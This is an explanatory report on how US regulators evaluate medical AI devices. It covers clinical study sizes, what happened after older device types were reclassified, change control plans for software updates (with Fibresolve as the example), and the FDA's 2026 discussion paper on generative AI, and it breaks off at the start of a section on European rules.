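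How long a clinical study needs to run depends on how common the disease is. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest retrospective tests on varied data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a later trial of at least 2,000 patients measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Three hospitals each enrolling 20 patients a week would reach 500 in about two months, though preparation and analysis could easily take longer than enrolment. If 5 per cent of the patients had the disease, the study would include 25 cases, and a program that caught 20 of them could plausibly have a true sensitivity of 61 to 91 per cent. In breast screening, 500 women would include two or three with cancer, far too few to measure sensitivity. A fixed minimum would therefore delay every product by a similar amount but provide useful evidence about only some of them.

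Avoiding recalls would save less time than a six-month clinical study takes. If testing explains the whole unadjusted difference in recall rates in the study by Ren and colleagues, it lowers the chance of a recall from 7.8 to 2.6 per cent. If each recall also sets the maker back 12 months, the rebuilding formula gives an average saving of 0.052 × 12, or about 0.6 months. Even if every recall set the maker back three years, testing would save less than two months. A maker that cares only about time to first use therefore has little reason to run the study. The case for requiring one has to rest on preventing failures that never lead to a recall, and on learning whether the product helps patients.

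Heavier requirements could lead some makers to offer even fewer functions in the United States or to leave the market. AuntMinnie reports that Harrison.ai claimed in its petition that companies already limit their US products, seeking clearance for a few narrow tasks, because the process is so burdensome. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that investors in medical AI start-ups reward clearance far more than evidence of benefit, so a young company may struggle to raise money for a trial it must finish before it can sell anything.

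Time-limited clearance avoids most of the delay to first use. A maker would go through the usual review, start selling and collect its data from hospitals that already use the product. Sales could pay for part of the study. The drawback is that hospitals would still use the product on patients before anyone had confirmed that it works, though only for a limited time. Hospitals might also hesitate to reorganise their work around software that could lose its clearance.

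The right time limit for a clearance is hard to choose. The median time from authorisation to recall in Ren's sample was 458 days, and a quarter of recalled devices took more than 1,092 days, about three years. A one-year clearance would have expired before most of these devices were recalled. Three years would be long enough for most accuracy studies, but the MASAI trial took almost five to report on interval cancers.

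The FDA can already order some makers to study a device after release, under Section 522. But Coleman (2025) reports in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency considers this authority limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Time-limited clearance would shift some of that burden to companies, because a clearance would end unless the maker acted, but FDA staff would still have to review the new data. At the recent pace of about 264 AI authorisations a year, a three-year limit would eventually produce a similar number of renewal applications each year. If reviewers fell behind, the agency would have to extend clearances without reviewing the data or take working products away from hospitals.

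## What happened when US regulators lightened the rules for older devices

Between 1980 and 2015, the FDA moved many established types of device into a lower risk class, which reduced what their makers had to do before selling them. Soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines went from high-risk Class III to moderate-risk Class II. Hospital beds and ventilator tubing went from Class II to low-risk Class I. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares reclassified device types with others that the FDA did not reclassify.

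Recall studies of AI devices count faults in products that exist, so they can't measure how many products a rule prevents. Rogers's study gives some idea of that number, but it covers older devices, mostly hardware.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Patent filings tend to rise over time whatever the FDA does, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. Rogers uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in filings for unaffected device types from the change for reclassified ones. Suppose filings for one kind of lens rose from 8 a year to 20 after the FDA moved it to a lower class, while filings for a similar lens that stayed in the higher class rose from 8 to 12. The estimated effect of the change of class would be the 12 extra filings for the first lens minus the 4 for the second, or 8 patents a year.

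This comparison works only if innovation in both lenses would have followed the same path without the rule change. If the FDA had chosen the first lens because innovation in it was already about to increase, that increase would be wrongly attributed to the rule change. Rogers gives two reasons to doubt that this happened. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends for years beforehand, and the timing of the changes depended more on procedure than on technology. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for soft contact lenses, largely because the data it needed were in companies' confidential applications.

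He also excludes the Class III changes that companies had requested from his main analysis. For those changes, patenting jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large. Companies may request a change when they already have something to sell.

Rogers uses three sets of comparison devices: types with similar figures beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified only later. The table shows changes relative to the first set, which he prefers.

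| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Change | Class II to I: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (may be chance) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No data | No data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (may be chance) | 0.21 | −0.4 (may be chance) |

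### From Class III to Class II

The FDA made this change on its own initiative for twelve device types. Patent filings rose by about 140 per cent and submissions of new devices by about 315 per cent. Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often as the earlier ones. Rogers matched patents to devices by keyword, which picked up some related inventions such as drugs. When he kept only the patents that a language model judged to describe a device, the increase in filings was about a third smaller in absolute numbers.

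Submissions jumped as soon as the new class took effect, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early products had probably already existed, either on sale in Europe or stuck in development because approval cost too much. Lighter review shortened their time to first use. The gradual rise in patents is better evidence than the jump in submissions that lighter review also led to new inventions.

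Newcomers gained the most. Before the change, a firm that had never dealt with the FDA entered a given device type about once in 14 years, and the estimates imply about once every two years afterwards. Among firms that had dealt with the FDA before, those with the least experience increased their submissions by roughly 850 per cent and those with the most by about 50 per cent. Peltzman's view is that review keeps products off the market, while Carpenter's theory is that it attracts firms by reassuring buyers. For established products, these results fit Peltzman's view better.

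The safety results are harder to interpret. Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly, which is true of most of his estimates. But with his preferred comparison devices, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a baseline of one every four years, and this is unlikely to be chance. The other two comparisons show increases of similar size, but with much more uncertainty. These are counts of reports, not rates per patient, so the increases may reflect more patients using more products. To check, Rogers would need to know how often doctors used each device, but he could link only three of the twelve types to insurance records.

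Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution discussed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* and summed up the adverse events after regulators lightened the rules as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". That still seems fair, because with twelve device types, one unusual product can shift the average and a real increase in harm could go undetected.

### From Class II to Class I

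Makers no longer needed any review before selling these devices. Patenting rose by about 62 per cent, although this could be due to chance when the preferred comparison devices are used. There is firmer evidence that competition increased, with a 72 per cent rise in new firms filing patents.

Rogers also reports that prices for outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32 per cent, measured as a difference in logarithms, which equals an ordinary fall of about 27 per cent. This estimate covers 15 device types that a language model matched to insurance claims. For the 48 types that human coders matched, the fall was about 13 per cent. Prices did not change noticeably after devices moved from Class III to Class II.

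Most surprisingly, serious adverse events seemed to fall after the FDA stopped reviewing these devices. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Yet before the change, each device type had only about one reported hospitalisation every seven years, and the table shows a fall of nearly two a year. Since a count can't fall by more than it started with, reports must have risen sharply for the comparison devices and much less for the deregulated ones. If reports rose from 0.1 to 3 a year for the comparison group and from 0.1 to 1 for the deregulated group, the method would record a fall of 2 for the deregulated group, even though its reports had increased tenfold.

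Fiedler suggested that the surge occurred because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, around the time many of the devices moved to Class I. When hardly anyone was reporting, two groups of devices could look alike even if one was much more dangerous. Their earlier similarity is therefore weak evidence of how they would have compared once the manufacturers' reports came in.

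Rogers accepts that the new reports probably inflate the fall, but he finds that serious events also fell in reports from other sources, such as hospitals, which had no such jump in coverage. Recalls fell too. From about seven years after the change, deregulated device types had about 0.5 fewer recalls a year than the comparison types, a reduction of roughly 50 per cent. These findings make it less likely that the whole improvement is an artefact of the database, but they don't establish how large the improvement was.

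### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers's main explanation for how devices could become safer without review is legal liability. In the early 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defeat an injury claim by showing that it had complied with the FDA's requirements, a defence that makers of Class I devices did not have. Makers whose devices no longer needed review therefore became easier to sue, which may have given them a stronger reason to prevent injuries than the review had.

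If so, large companies should respond more than small ones, because a small company can go bankrupt and leave damages unpaid. Suppose a design has a 10 per cent chance of causing injuries worth $50 million in damages, and a $2 million change would prevent them. The change would save a large company $5 million in damages on average. It would save a company with only $10 million to lose $1 million, which is less than the change costs, so that company would be better off leaving the design alone.

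Rogers finds that after deregulation, the chance that a company's patents mentioned safety rose by more than 150 per cent among the largest companies and by less among smaller ones. Serious adverse events also fell less among small companies than among large ones.

Rogers then looks at 2015, when the FDA freed more than 200 further Class II types from review. Most of their makers already faced lawsuits, because the Supreme Court had weakened their defence in the 1996 case *Medtronic v. Lohr*. This time neither serious adverse events nor recalls changed noticeably. Rogers takes this as a sign that liability had produced the earlier improvement. But we would also expect this result if the earlier improvement came from the new manufacturers' reports, since the database changes Fiedler lists were all in the 1990s.

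The court's decision weakened the defence for Class II devices in the same year as the first big round of deregulation, so many makers would have faced more lawsuits even if the FDA had changed nothing. This makes it hard to say how much of the added liability came from deregulation.

The 2015 round is probably the better guide to current policy. There is no sign that dropping review then made devices safer or more dangerous, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

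### When a device is old enough

Rogers also argues that makers learn a lot from testing before sale when a technology is new and they are still discovering how it can fail. Once they know the main faults and have written standards to prevent them, another review adds less.

To test this, he dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and measured how the share of adverse-event reports that were serious changed after reclassification. After moves from Class III to Class II, the share tended to rise for device types less than about 30 years old and fall for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. Early reclassification can therefore raise risk, although moves out of Class III also increase invention most when they happen early.

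These ages are rough because a language model supplied many of the dates, and its answers matched hand-collected ones only moderately well. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age was weaker, and for moves to Class I it could easily be due to chance.

He points out that more than 80 per cent of Class III types and a quarter of Class II types have already passed these ages, and he estimates that reclassifying one more type would bring benefits of about $53 million a year. Fiedler doubted that the Class III results would apply widely, because the types the FDA had reclassified were very different from those it had kept in Class III. In slides for an earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers himself gives an example of how selective the agency was. Before digital mammography machines changed class, an expert panel cited a study that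 had found them as good as film. Many types over 30 years old may have no such evidence.

The version Fiedler read put companies' financial gain at 20 per cent of the market value of the new patents. He also asked whether that was the right share and whether the estimate allowed for the cost of research.

### What review costs and what it teaches

Figures for the cost of device review often come from one industry survey, *FDA Impact on US Medical Technology Innovation*, by Josh Makower and two co-authors (2010). According to Rogers, 204 mostly early-stage companies reported their own costs. On average, a 510(k) clearance cost them $24 million and delayed sales by ten months. Taking a device from concept to premarket approval (PMA) cost $94 million, including about $75 million to meet the FDA's requirements.

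Those companies had an interest in making the FDA look expensive, and they might have run some of the clinical studies anyway to persuade doctors to buy. The figures are also a poor guide to AI devices, for which Almarie and colleagues found a median 510(k) review time of five months in 2024.

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied what doctors get for that money. They compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, which hold open narrowed heart arteries, from 2004 to 2013. In the United States, stents were Class III devices, and makers had to show that they were safe and effective, often through large randomised trials. European certifiers looked only at safety.

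| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 20% (sold only in Europe) | 85% |
| Average patients per published trial | 280 (sold only in Europe) | 1,313 |

Stents reached first use sooner in Europe, but most of those sold only there had no published trial to show that they worked. Grennan and Town then looked at how European hospitals used stents that were undergoing American trials. Use of those stents grew and became steadier over time, as it would if doctors were learning from the trials. Use of stents outside the American trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, perhaps because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which results.

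The two economists used these data to build a model that weighs better-informed choices against later access and abandoned products. In the model, the combined benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which raised it by about 4 to 6 per cent. The FDA's actual requirements were close to that length. Without testing, many patients would have chosen a different treatment, so the market would have shrunk. This supports Carpenter's argument about confidence, at least for new and risky products. Writing for the London School of Economics, the economists called Europe's newer clinical requirements "a step in the right direction" but urged care in applying the results beyond stents.

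The right amount of testing depends on how much doctors already know. When Grennan and Town halved the uncertainty about the quality of new stents, the best length of extra testing fell to between zero and five months, and the gain from it almost vanished. Uncertainty should shrink as a technology ages, so Rogers's results for older devices are compatible with theirs.

Each study also omits something the other measures. Grennan and Town take the list of inventions as given, so they can't count a stent that nobody designed because approval would have cost too much. Rogers counts new inventions, but a patent or a submission doesn't show that a product helps patients.

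Reclassification also comes too late to help the first company in a new market. Stern's 2017 research on high-risk heart devices found that this company tends to face a longer PMA review than its followers. By the time the FDA moves the category to a lower class, the company has already paid for its trials, and its competitors can enter more cheaply. A company that expects this may decide to wait for another to go first.

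### How far this carries to AI

Most AI devices are already in Class II, so Rogers's results for moves to Class I are the closest match for AI. Harrison.ai asked for a similar change in its petition.

Few AI devices are old enough to come near his thresholds. Even CAD for mammograms, one of the oldest kinds, reached the US market only 28 years ago. Age may also matter less for software. Hospital beds fail in much the same ways everywhere, so experience with old beds helps the makers of new ones, but years of experience with CAD's false marks are little help in predicting which cancers a deep learning program will miss. Even an unchanged program can perform differently from one hospital to the next, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore did.

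Liability can replace review only if patients can discover their injuries and trace them to the product. Someone whose hospital bed collapses can do both. A woman who learns that she has cancer a year after a clear mammogram can't easily tell whether the software missed it, whether the radiologist would have found it unaided, or whether it was visible at all. If she sues, it will probably be the radiologist or the hospital.

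Bankruptcy may be no more of a problem for AI devices than for other devices. Stern found that publicly listed companies made 39 per cent of 303 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2022, compared with 31 per cent of all devices in the same specialties. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would press them to make safer products. But insurers need a record of past harm to set a price.

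Rogers notes that courts still typically protect makers of Class II devices from injury claims where the FDA has set special controls, as it has for sepsis software like the ImmunoScore. If the FDA stopped reviewing such a product but kept the special controls, the maker might avoid both the review and many of the lawsuits meant to replace it.

Reports of harm from AI devices are scarce. Only 9 of the 303 devices in Stern's sample, or 3 per cent, had any adverse-event report within two years of clearance, compared with 14 per cent of all devices. Among devices cleared by the end of 2020, which had more time to accumulate reports, the figures were 7 and 16 per cent. Stern considered this a tentatively good sign. It may be, but a gradual loss of accuracy would not appear in these reports. If the FDA exempted radiology software from review and someone repeated Rogers's comparison ten years later,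 they might find no increase in serious adverse events even if the software had become worse.

Better records of how devices perform in ordinary use would make lighter review easier to defend. In Grennan and Town's model, if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from clinical trials, at no extra cost, stents would need no trials beyond Europe's minimum, and the total benefit would be 15 to 18 per cent higher. To build such records for radiology software, hospitals would have to compare what the program reported with what doctors later diagnosed, as the MASAI researchers did when they counted interval cancers.

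## US rules for medical AI that changes after release

The reclassifications Rogers studied changed what a maker had to do before selling a new device. Software makers also need to know what rules apply to changes after a sale, because they can retrain a program in days and may want to do so several times a year.

US device law is largely designed for products that don't change after FDA review. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues explain in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) that makers therefore "lock" a model before release, which stops it learning, and must apply again if they make a clinically significant change. In the meantime, data that could improve the model goes unused. If patients or scanners change, the locked model gets worse, so a rule meant to keep a device dependable can make it less dependable.

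Bundling improvements into one application makes the delay longer. Suppose a maker finishes a small improvement every three months, and each 510(k) review takes five months, about the median for AI devices in 2024. If the maker applies for each improvement separately, each waits five months, but the maker has to prepare four applications a year. If it applies once, at the end of the year, the four improvements wait 14, 11, 8 and 5 months, or 9.5 on average. An improvement too small to justify an application may never reach hospitals.

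The rule does have a purpose, since an update can also make some results worse, as the newer version of Transpara did.

### The precertification pilot

The FDA first tried to solve this problem by assessing companies instead of individual products. In 2017 it chose nine firms, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, for a precertification pilot. Under the plan, the FDA would examine how well a company designed, tested and monitored its software. A company that passed could release lower-risk products with a shorter review, or none, and would share data on how they performed in use.

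The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. Few products had gone through it, and the FDA concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a scheme. The pilot also relied on the assumption that a company with good habits will make a good next product. The FDA rejected a similar assumption in Harrison.ai's petition.

Congress did give the FDA a narrower power in a spending bill at the end of 2022. According to MedTech Dive, the bill allowed the agency to authorise predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which a maker sets out future updates in advance. The FDA had already accepted a few plans by then, the first as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington. With a plan, the agency judges specific changes to a specific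 device, so it does not have to trust the company in general.

### A change control plan, part by part

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their impact. Manufacturers can include a plan in a 510(k), De Novo or PMA submission. An update made under a plan can't change what the device is for, and it must maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness.

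Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is one of the few devices with a published account of an update made under a plan. It reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and when a scan is inconclusive the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries some risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its plan through De Novo in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

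The **description of modifications** lists what the maker may change. Carvalho and colleagues give retraining on new data and adding new inputs as typical examples. The maker must also state whether the change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Fibresolve's first version used only the CT scan. The update added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). The program combines the two models' results. If any of those three facts is missing, it uses the first version.

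In the **modification protocol**, the maker explains how it will handle data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and what result will count as a pass. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one and kept the training patients separate from the test patients. The update then had to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. It also had to be non-inferior to the first version, which meant ruling out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either measure.

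The test used the same 300 patients from two US centres on whom the company had validated the first version. Surgeons had taken tissue from about 95 per cent of them, so the diagnoses were unusually reliable.

| Fibresolve | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: fibrosis cases found, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| All scans: other patients correctly cleared, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
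| Thin-slice diagnostic scans: cases found, of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice diagnostic scans: others cleared, of 97 | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

The last two rows cover the detailed scans the company intends the device for. The update passed, but the improvement was small. The published figures imply that the two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients and that the new one was right on eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version found only about 12 per cent of cases.

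A slightly worse program would also have met the pass mark. The new version's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. If the two versions had swapped results, the interval would have run from −9.1 to 1.2, and the update would have passed despite finding three fewer cases. A company has little reason to release such an update, but it might do so if the new version were cheaper to run.

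Small losses could add up if a maker compared each version only with the one before it. Five updates that each lost 3 points might all pass, yet together they would lower sensitivity by 15 points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the update with the version that the FDA had authorised, and doing the same for later updates would prevent this. Afdideh and colleagues built the same safeguard into their system for managing updates. In one of their tests, a retrained sepsis model's sensitivity fell from 0.723 to 0.702. The system refers any model with a sensitivity below 0.66 to clinicians, but it also referred this one because it had lost more than 1.5 points against a fixed reference. They chose these thresholds only as illustrations, but the 1.5-point allowance is far smaller than Fibresolve's 10 points.

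Reusing the test patients made the comparison precise, because any difference had to come from the software. But the patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test doesn't measure how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. And a company that tests many updates on the same 300 people will eventually favour versions that happen to suit them. The protocol also called for a check that the update was no worse in any subgroup. The researchers compared many subgroups but describe the results as exploratory because some groups were very small.

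**Impact assessment.** Here the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe only two parts of Fibresolve's plan, using terms from a 2019 FDA paper, and mention no separate impact assessment. Fibresolve does address one obvious risk by falling back to its first version when a hospital has not measured a patient's lung capacity. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients.

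### How much time a plan saves

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under the older rules an improvement like theirs "could take years" to reach patients, and that the plan shortened this substantially. They did not measure the time saved or give the update's release date. Without a plan, IMVARIA could probably have applied through 510(k) with the first version as the predicate. Review would have taken roughly five months, based on the 2024 median, plus the time to prepare the application. IMVARIA would have needed much the same accuracy test either way.

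Those months made little difference to patients, because this update was barely better than the previous version. A plan would matter more when a maker needs to correct a serious loss of accuracy. But a plan does not shorten the time it takes to show that a device benefits patients. The Fibresolve study measured accuracy and did not examine whether patients avoided biopsies or started treatment earlier.

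Better figures will be hard to get because the FDA's clearance records don't show when hospitals received updates covered by a maker's plan. The maker does not apply to the agency before releasing those updates. Researchers would need each company to report when it released them and how much extra time it spent writing the plan and getting it through review.

### Why so few devices have plans

Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues searched FDA databases and found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Use may be growing. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the other 28 plans date from 2025, which would be roughly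 one in ten of that year's AI devices.

Dabek's team also found that the published information included a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, a scheme for notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. Even when all four are included, a hospital may not have enough information to judge an update. For Fibresolve, for example, the size of the permitted loss matters at least as much as whether a protocol exists.

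Most makers with a plan for notifying users intended to announce updates by changing the label or instructions, which a busy radiologist could easily overlook. Only 33 per cent would show a notice in the program, and 30 per cent would write to users directly. A doctor who doesn't know about an update may keep compensating for a fault that the maker has corrected, or miss a new one.

People who work with device makers offer several reasons for the low numbers. Ashkon Rasooli, a consultant, told MedTech Dive in early 2025 that companies often plan only their next release, whereas a plan requires them to know how the product will develop. He also said that the FDA's main complaint about plans was a lack of detail. LaDale George, a lawyer, said that companies find it hard to reveal how their algorithms work. Erez Kaminski, whose firm sells compliance software, said that many are not used to managing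 frequent changes. All three may be right, but they make their living partly by helping companies with such problems.

Afdideh and colleagues point to gaps in the rules. US and European regulators say what a company must do, but not which measurements should trigger an update, how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable or how to test for drift. The company has to propose its own answers, which the reviewer may reject. Europe has no equivalent of the US plan, though its AI Act allows some changes agreed in advance.

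Inexperience with the FDA seems a weaker explanation, because Dabek's team found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. The team concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained.

The limits on what a plan can cover may be one of these barriers. A maker can release minor changes without an application, so it doesn't need a plan for those. A plan also can't add a new use, such as detecting a second disease, which may be the change most likely to bring in new customers. Plans are therefore useful only for improvements that are clinically important, predictable years ahead and within the device's original purpose. Some companies have many of these. Beacon Biosignals, which makes devices that monitor brain activity during sleep, has two plans that let it retrain its software as it collects more data. Other companies may have none, and for them going without a plan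 is not the "missed opportunity" that Dabek's team described.

Timing probably explains part of the rest, because most companies whose devices the FDA authorised in 2023 and 2024 applied before the final guidance appeared. If plans are still rare among devices authorised in 2027, the newness of the guidance will be a poor explanation.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A plan works best when the maker controls the model and can describe its next version, and generative AI makes both harder. Many products that write text or hold conversations run on a large model from another company, which may change it without asking the device maker. Users can type anything into these products, and the same question may get different answers on different days.

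On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to final guidance only after several years.

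Risk has two axes. The first is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four steps on this axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays some of the agency's examples of how risk varies. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is much riskier than advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, even though the program only provides words. A program that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the program adds "talk to your doctor". Sending everyone to hospital also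 counts as an error, so a maker can't use that approach to make a program look safe.

The FDA suggests that the evidence it requires could increase with risk. According to Covington, however, the agency does not say how much evidence each risk level would need, or how the levels correspond to Classes I, II and III. It also does not settle which of these products are devices.

Nobody can test every question a patient might ask. The FDA is therefore considering **competency assessment**, an approach modelled on the training of doctors, who qualify by passing exams and practising under supervision. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large set of standard tests. Innolitics lists ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question. Refusing too many reasonable questions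 would count as a failure. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

Clinical confirmation would come next. It could include tests on past data, silent deployment, prospective studies, conversations with actors trained to play patients, and clinicians' reviews of the program's answers to real cases. When there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the program with a panel of clinicians or with a typical doctor.

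Medical exams test only a sample of what a doctor should know, but examiners can assume that someone who passes also has ordinary abilities they did not test. That assumption is not safe for software, which may answer hard questions well and still fail at something simple. Software may also have seen the questions before, because developers train large models on huge amounts of public text, and the FDA recognises this problem. Clinical confirmation can partly address the risk of simple failures, provided that the cases are varied enough.

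### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should rely more on postmarket monitoring and accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. Such monitoring could involve repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watching for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues strongly for trading studies before release for monitoring afterward. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and a young company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues while the product is in use and can find faults that nobody thought to test for. It can also reveal that a supplier has changed the underlying model without notice. In 2024 the firm suggested to the FDA that a fixed test be rerun every night.

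How well monitoring protects patients depends on how much of the output someone checks. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a program answers 50,000 patient messages a month, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and clinicians review 200 answers a month. After three months, they have read 600 answers and are more likely than not to have seen no dangerous ones, although the program has given about 150. They need to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. That takes 15 months, during which patients receive about 750 dangerous answers.

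If the program had run silently first, clinicians could have reviewed the same 3,000 answers before any patient saw them. This would have taken the same amount of reading and exposed far fewer patients to faults, but it would have delayed the release. Monitoring after release is a better substitute for testing beforehand when faults are common and easy to spot, or when they appear only once real patients use the program.

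There is also reason to doubt that the promised monitoring would happen. The FDA says its power to order studies after release is limited, and Grennan and Town found that doctors learned very little about stents from ordinary use. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows some questions about effectiveness to be settled with data collected after release, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. It may hesitate partly because withdrawing a product that hospitals depend on is harder than delaying one they have never used.

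Regulators have little experience with these products. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc talks with the patient, but medical decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may explain why the two sources disagree.

### How patients, clinicians and companies responded

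The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Those groups had already disagreed about monitoring when the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting, and manufacturers opposed monitoring requirements for all devices and wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. If those positions hold, the proposed exchange will be hard to carry out. Companies would welcome lighter review before release, but neither they nor the doctors seem eager to take on the extra monitoring that is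 supposed to justify it.

Radiologists and manufacturers have also disagreed over whether generative AI needs new rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the manufacturers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update the regulatory routes to market.

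The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, hospitals and developers of large AI models, responded to the discussion paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a maker needs, but not as a new way of classifying devices. It fears that a small difference in how a product is described could greatly change the maker's obligations, so that companies would design products to qualify for lighter requirements. It asks for clear criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually with risk. These requests conflict to some extent, because clear criteria tend to create the sharp cutoffs that companies then design around.

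The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have makers test the tasks a device is meant to do and report where it is unreliable. This would guard against reading too much into an exam score. But a program that accepts any question will be given tasks its maker did not list, which is why the FDA looked beyond task-by-task testing. Makers could combine the two approaches by testing the listed tasks thoroughly and also testing whether the program declines other tasks.

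The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume a product is riskier just because its user is a patient. The FDA is cautious because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong, but this concern applies much more to a tool that tells someone to change a dose today than to one that suggests topics for the next appointment.

### Models built in hospitals, and proposals before Congress

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

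When a hospital builds its own model, the developers train it on the kind of patients it will serve, which avoids a common cause of failure. They can also watch how colleagues use it and correct it quickly. But the hospital would be checking its own work, and its staff may be reluctant to abandon a model they spent years building. The argument for separate rules for academic centres also weakens once a model leaves the hospital that built it, as TREWS did when it became a commercial product. Such rules would also do little for small hospitals, which can rarely build their own models.

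The FDA had not turned its discussion paper into guidance by early November 2026, when Reuter described the agency as still planning to develop a policy. Congress may act on updates first. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes the PATIENT AI Act, a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Cassidy's committee is accepting comments until 1 December. Rolling review could help makers whose improvements are hard to predict, because they would not have to describe each one years in advance. Unlike a change control plan, it would require FDA staff to look at each change, so the time saved would depend on how many reviewers the agency has.

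## European medical AI under two overlapping laws

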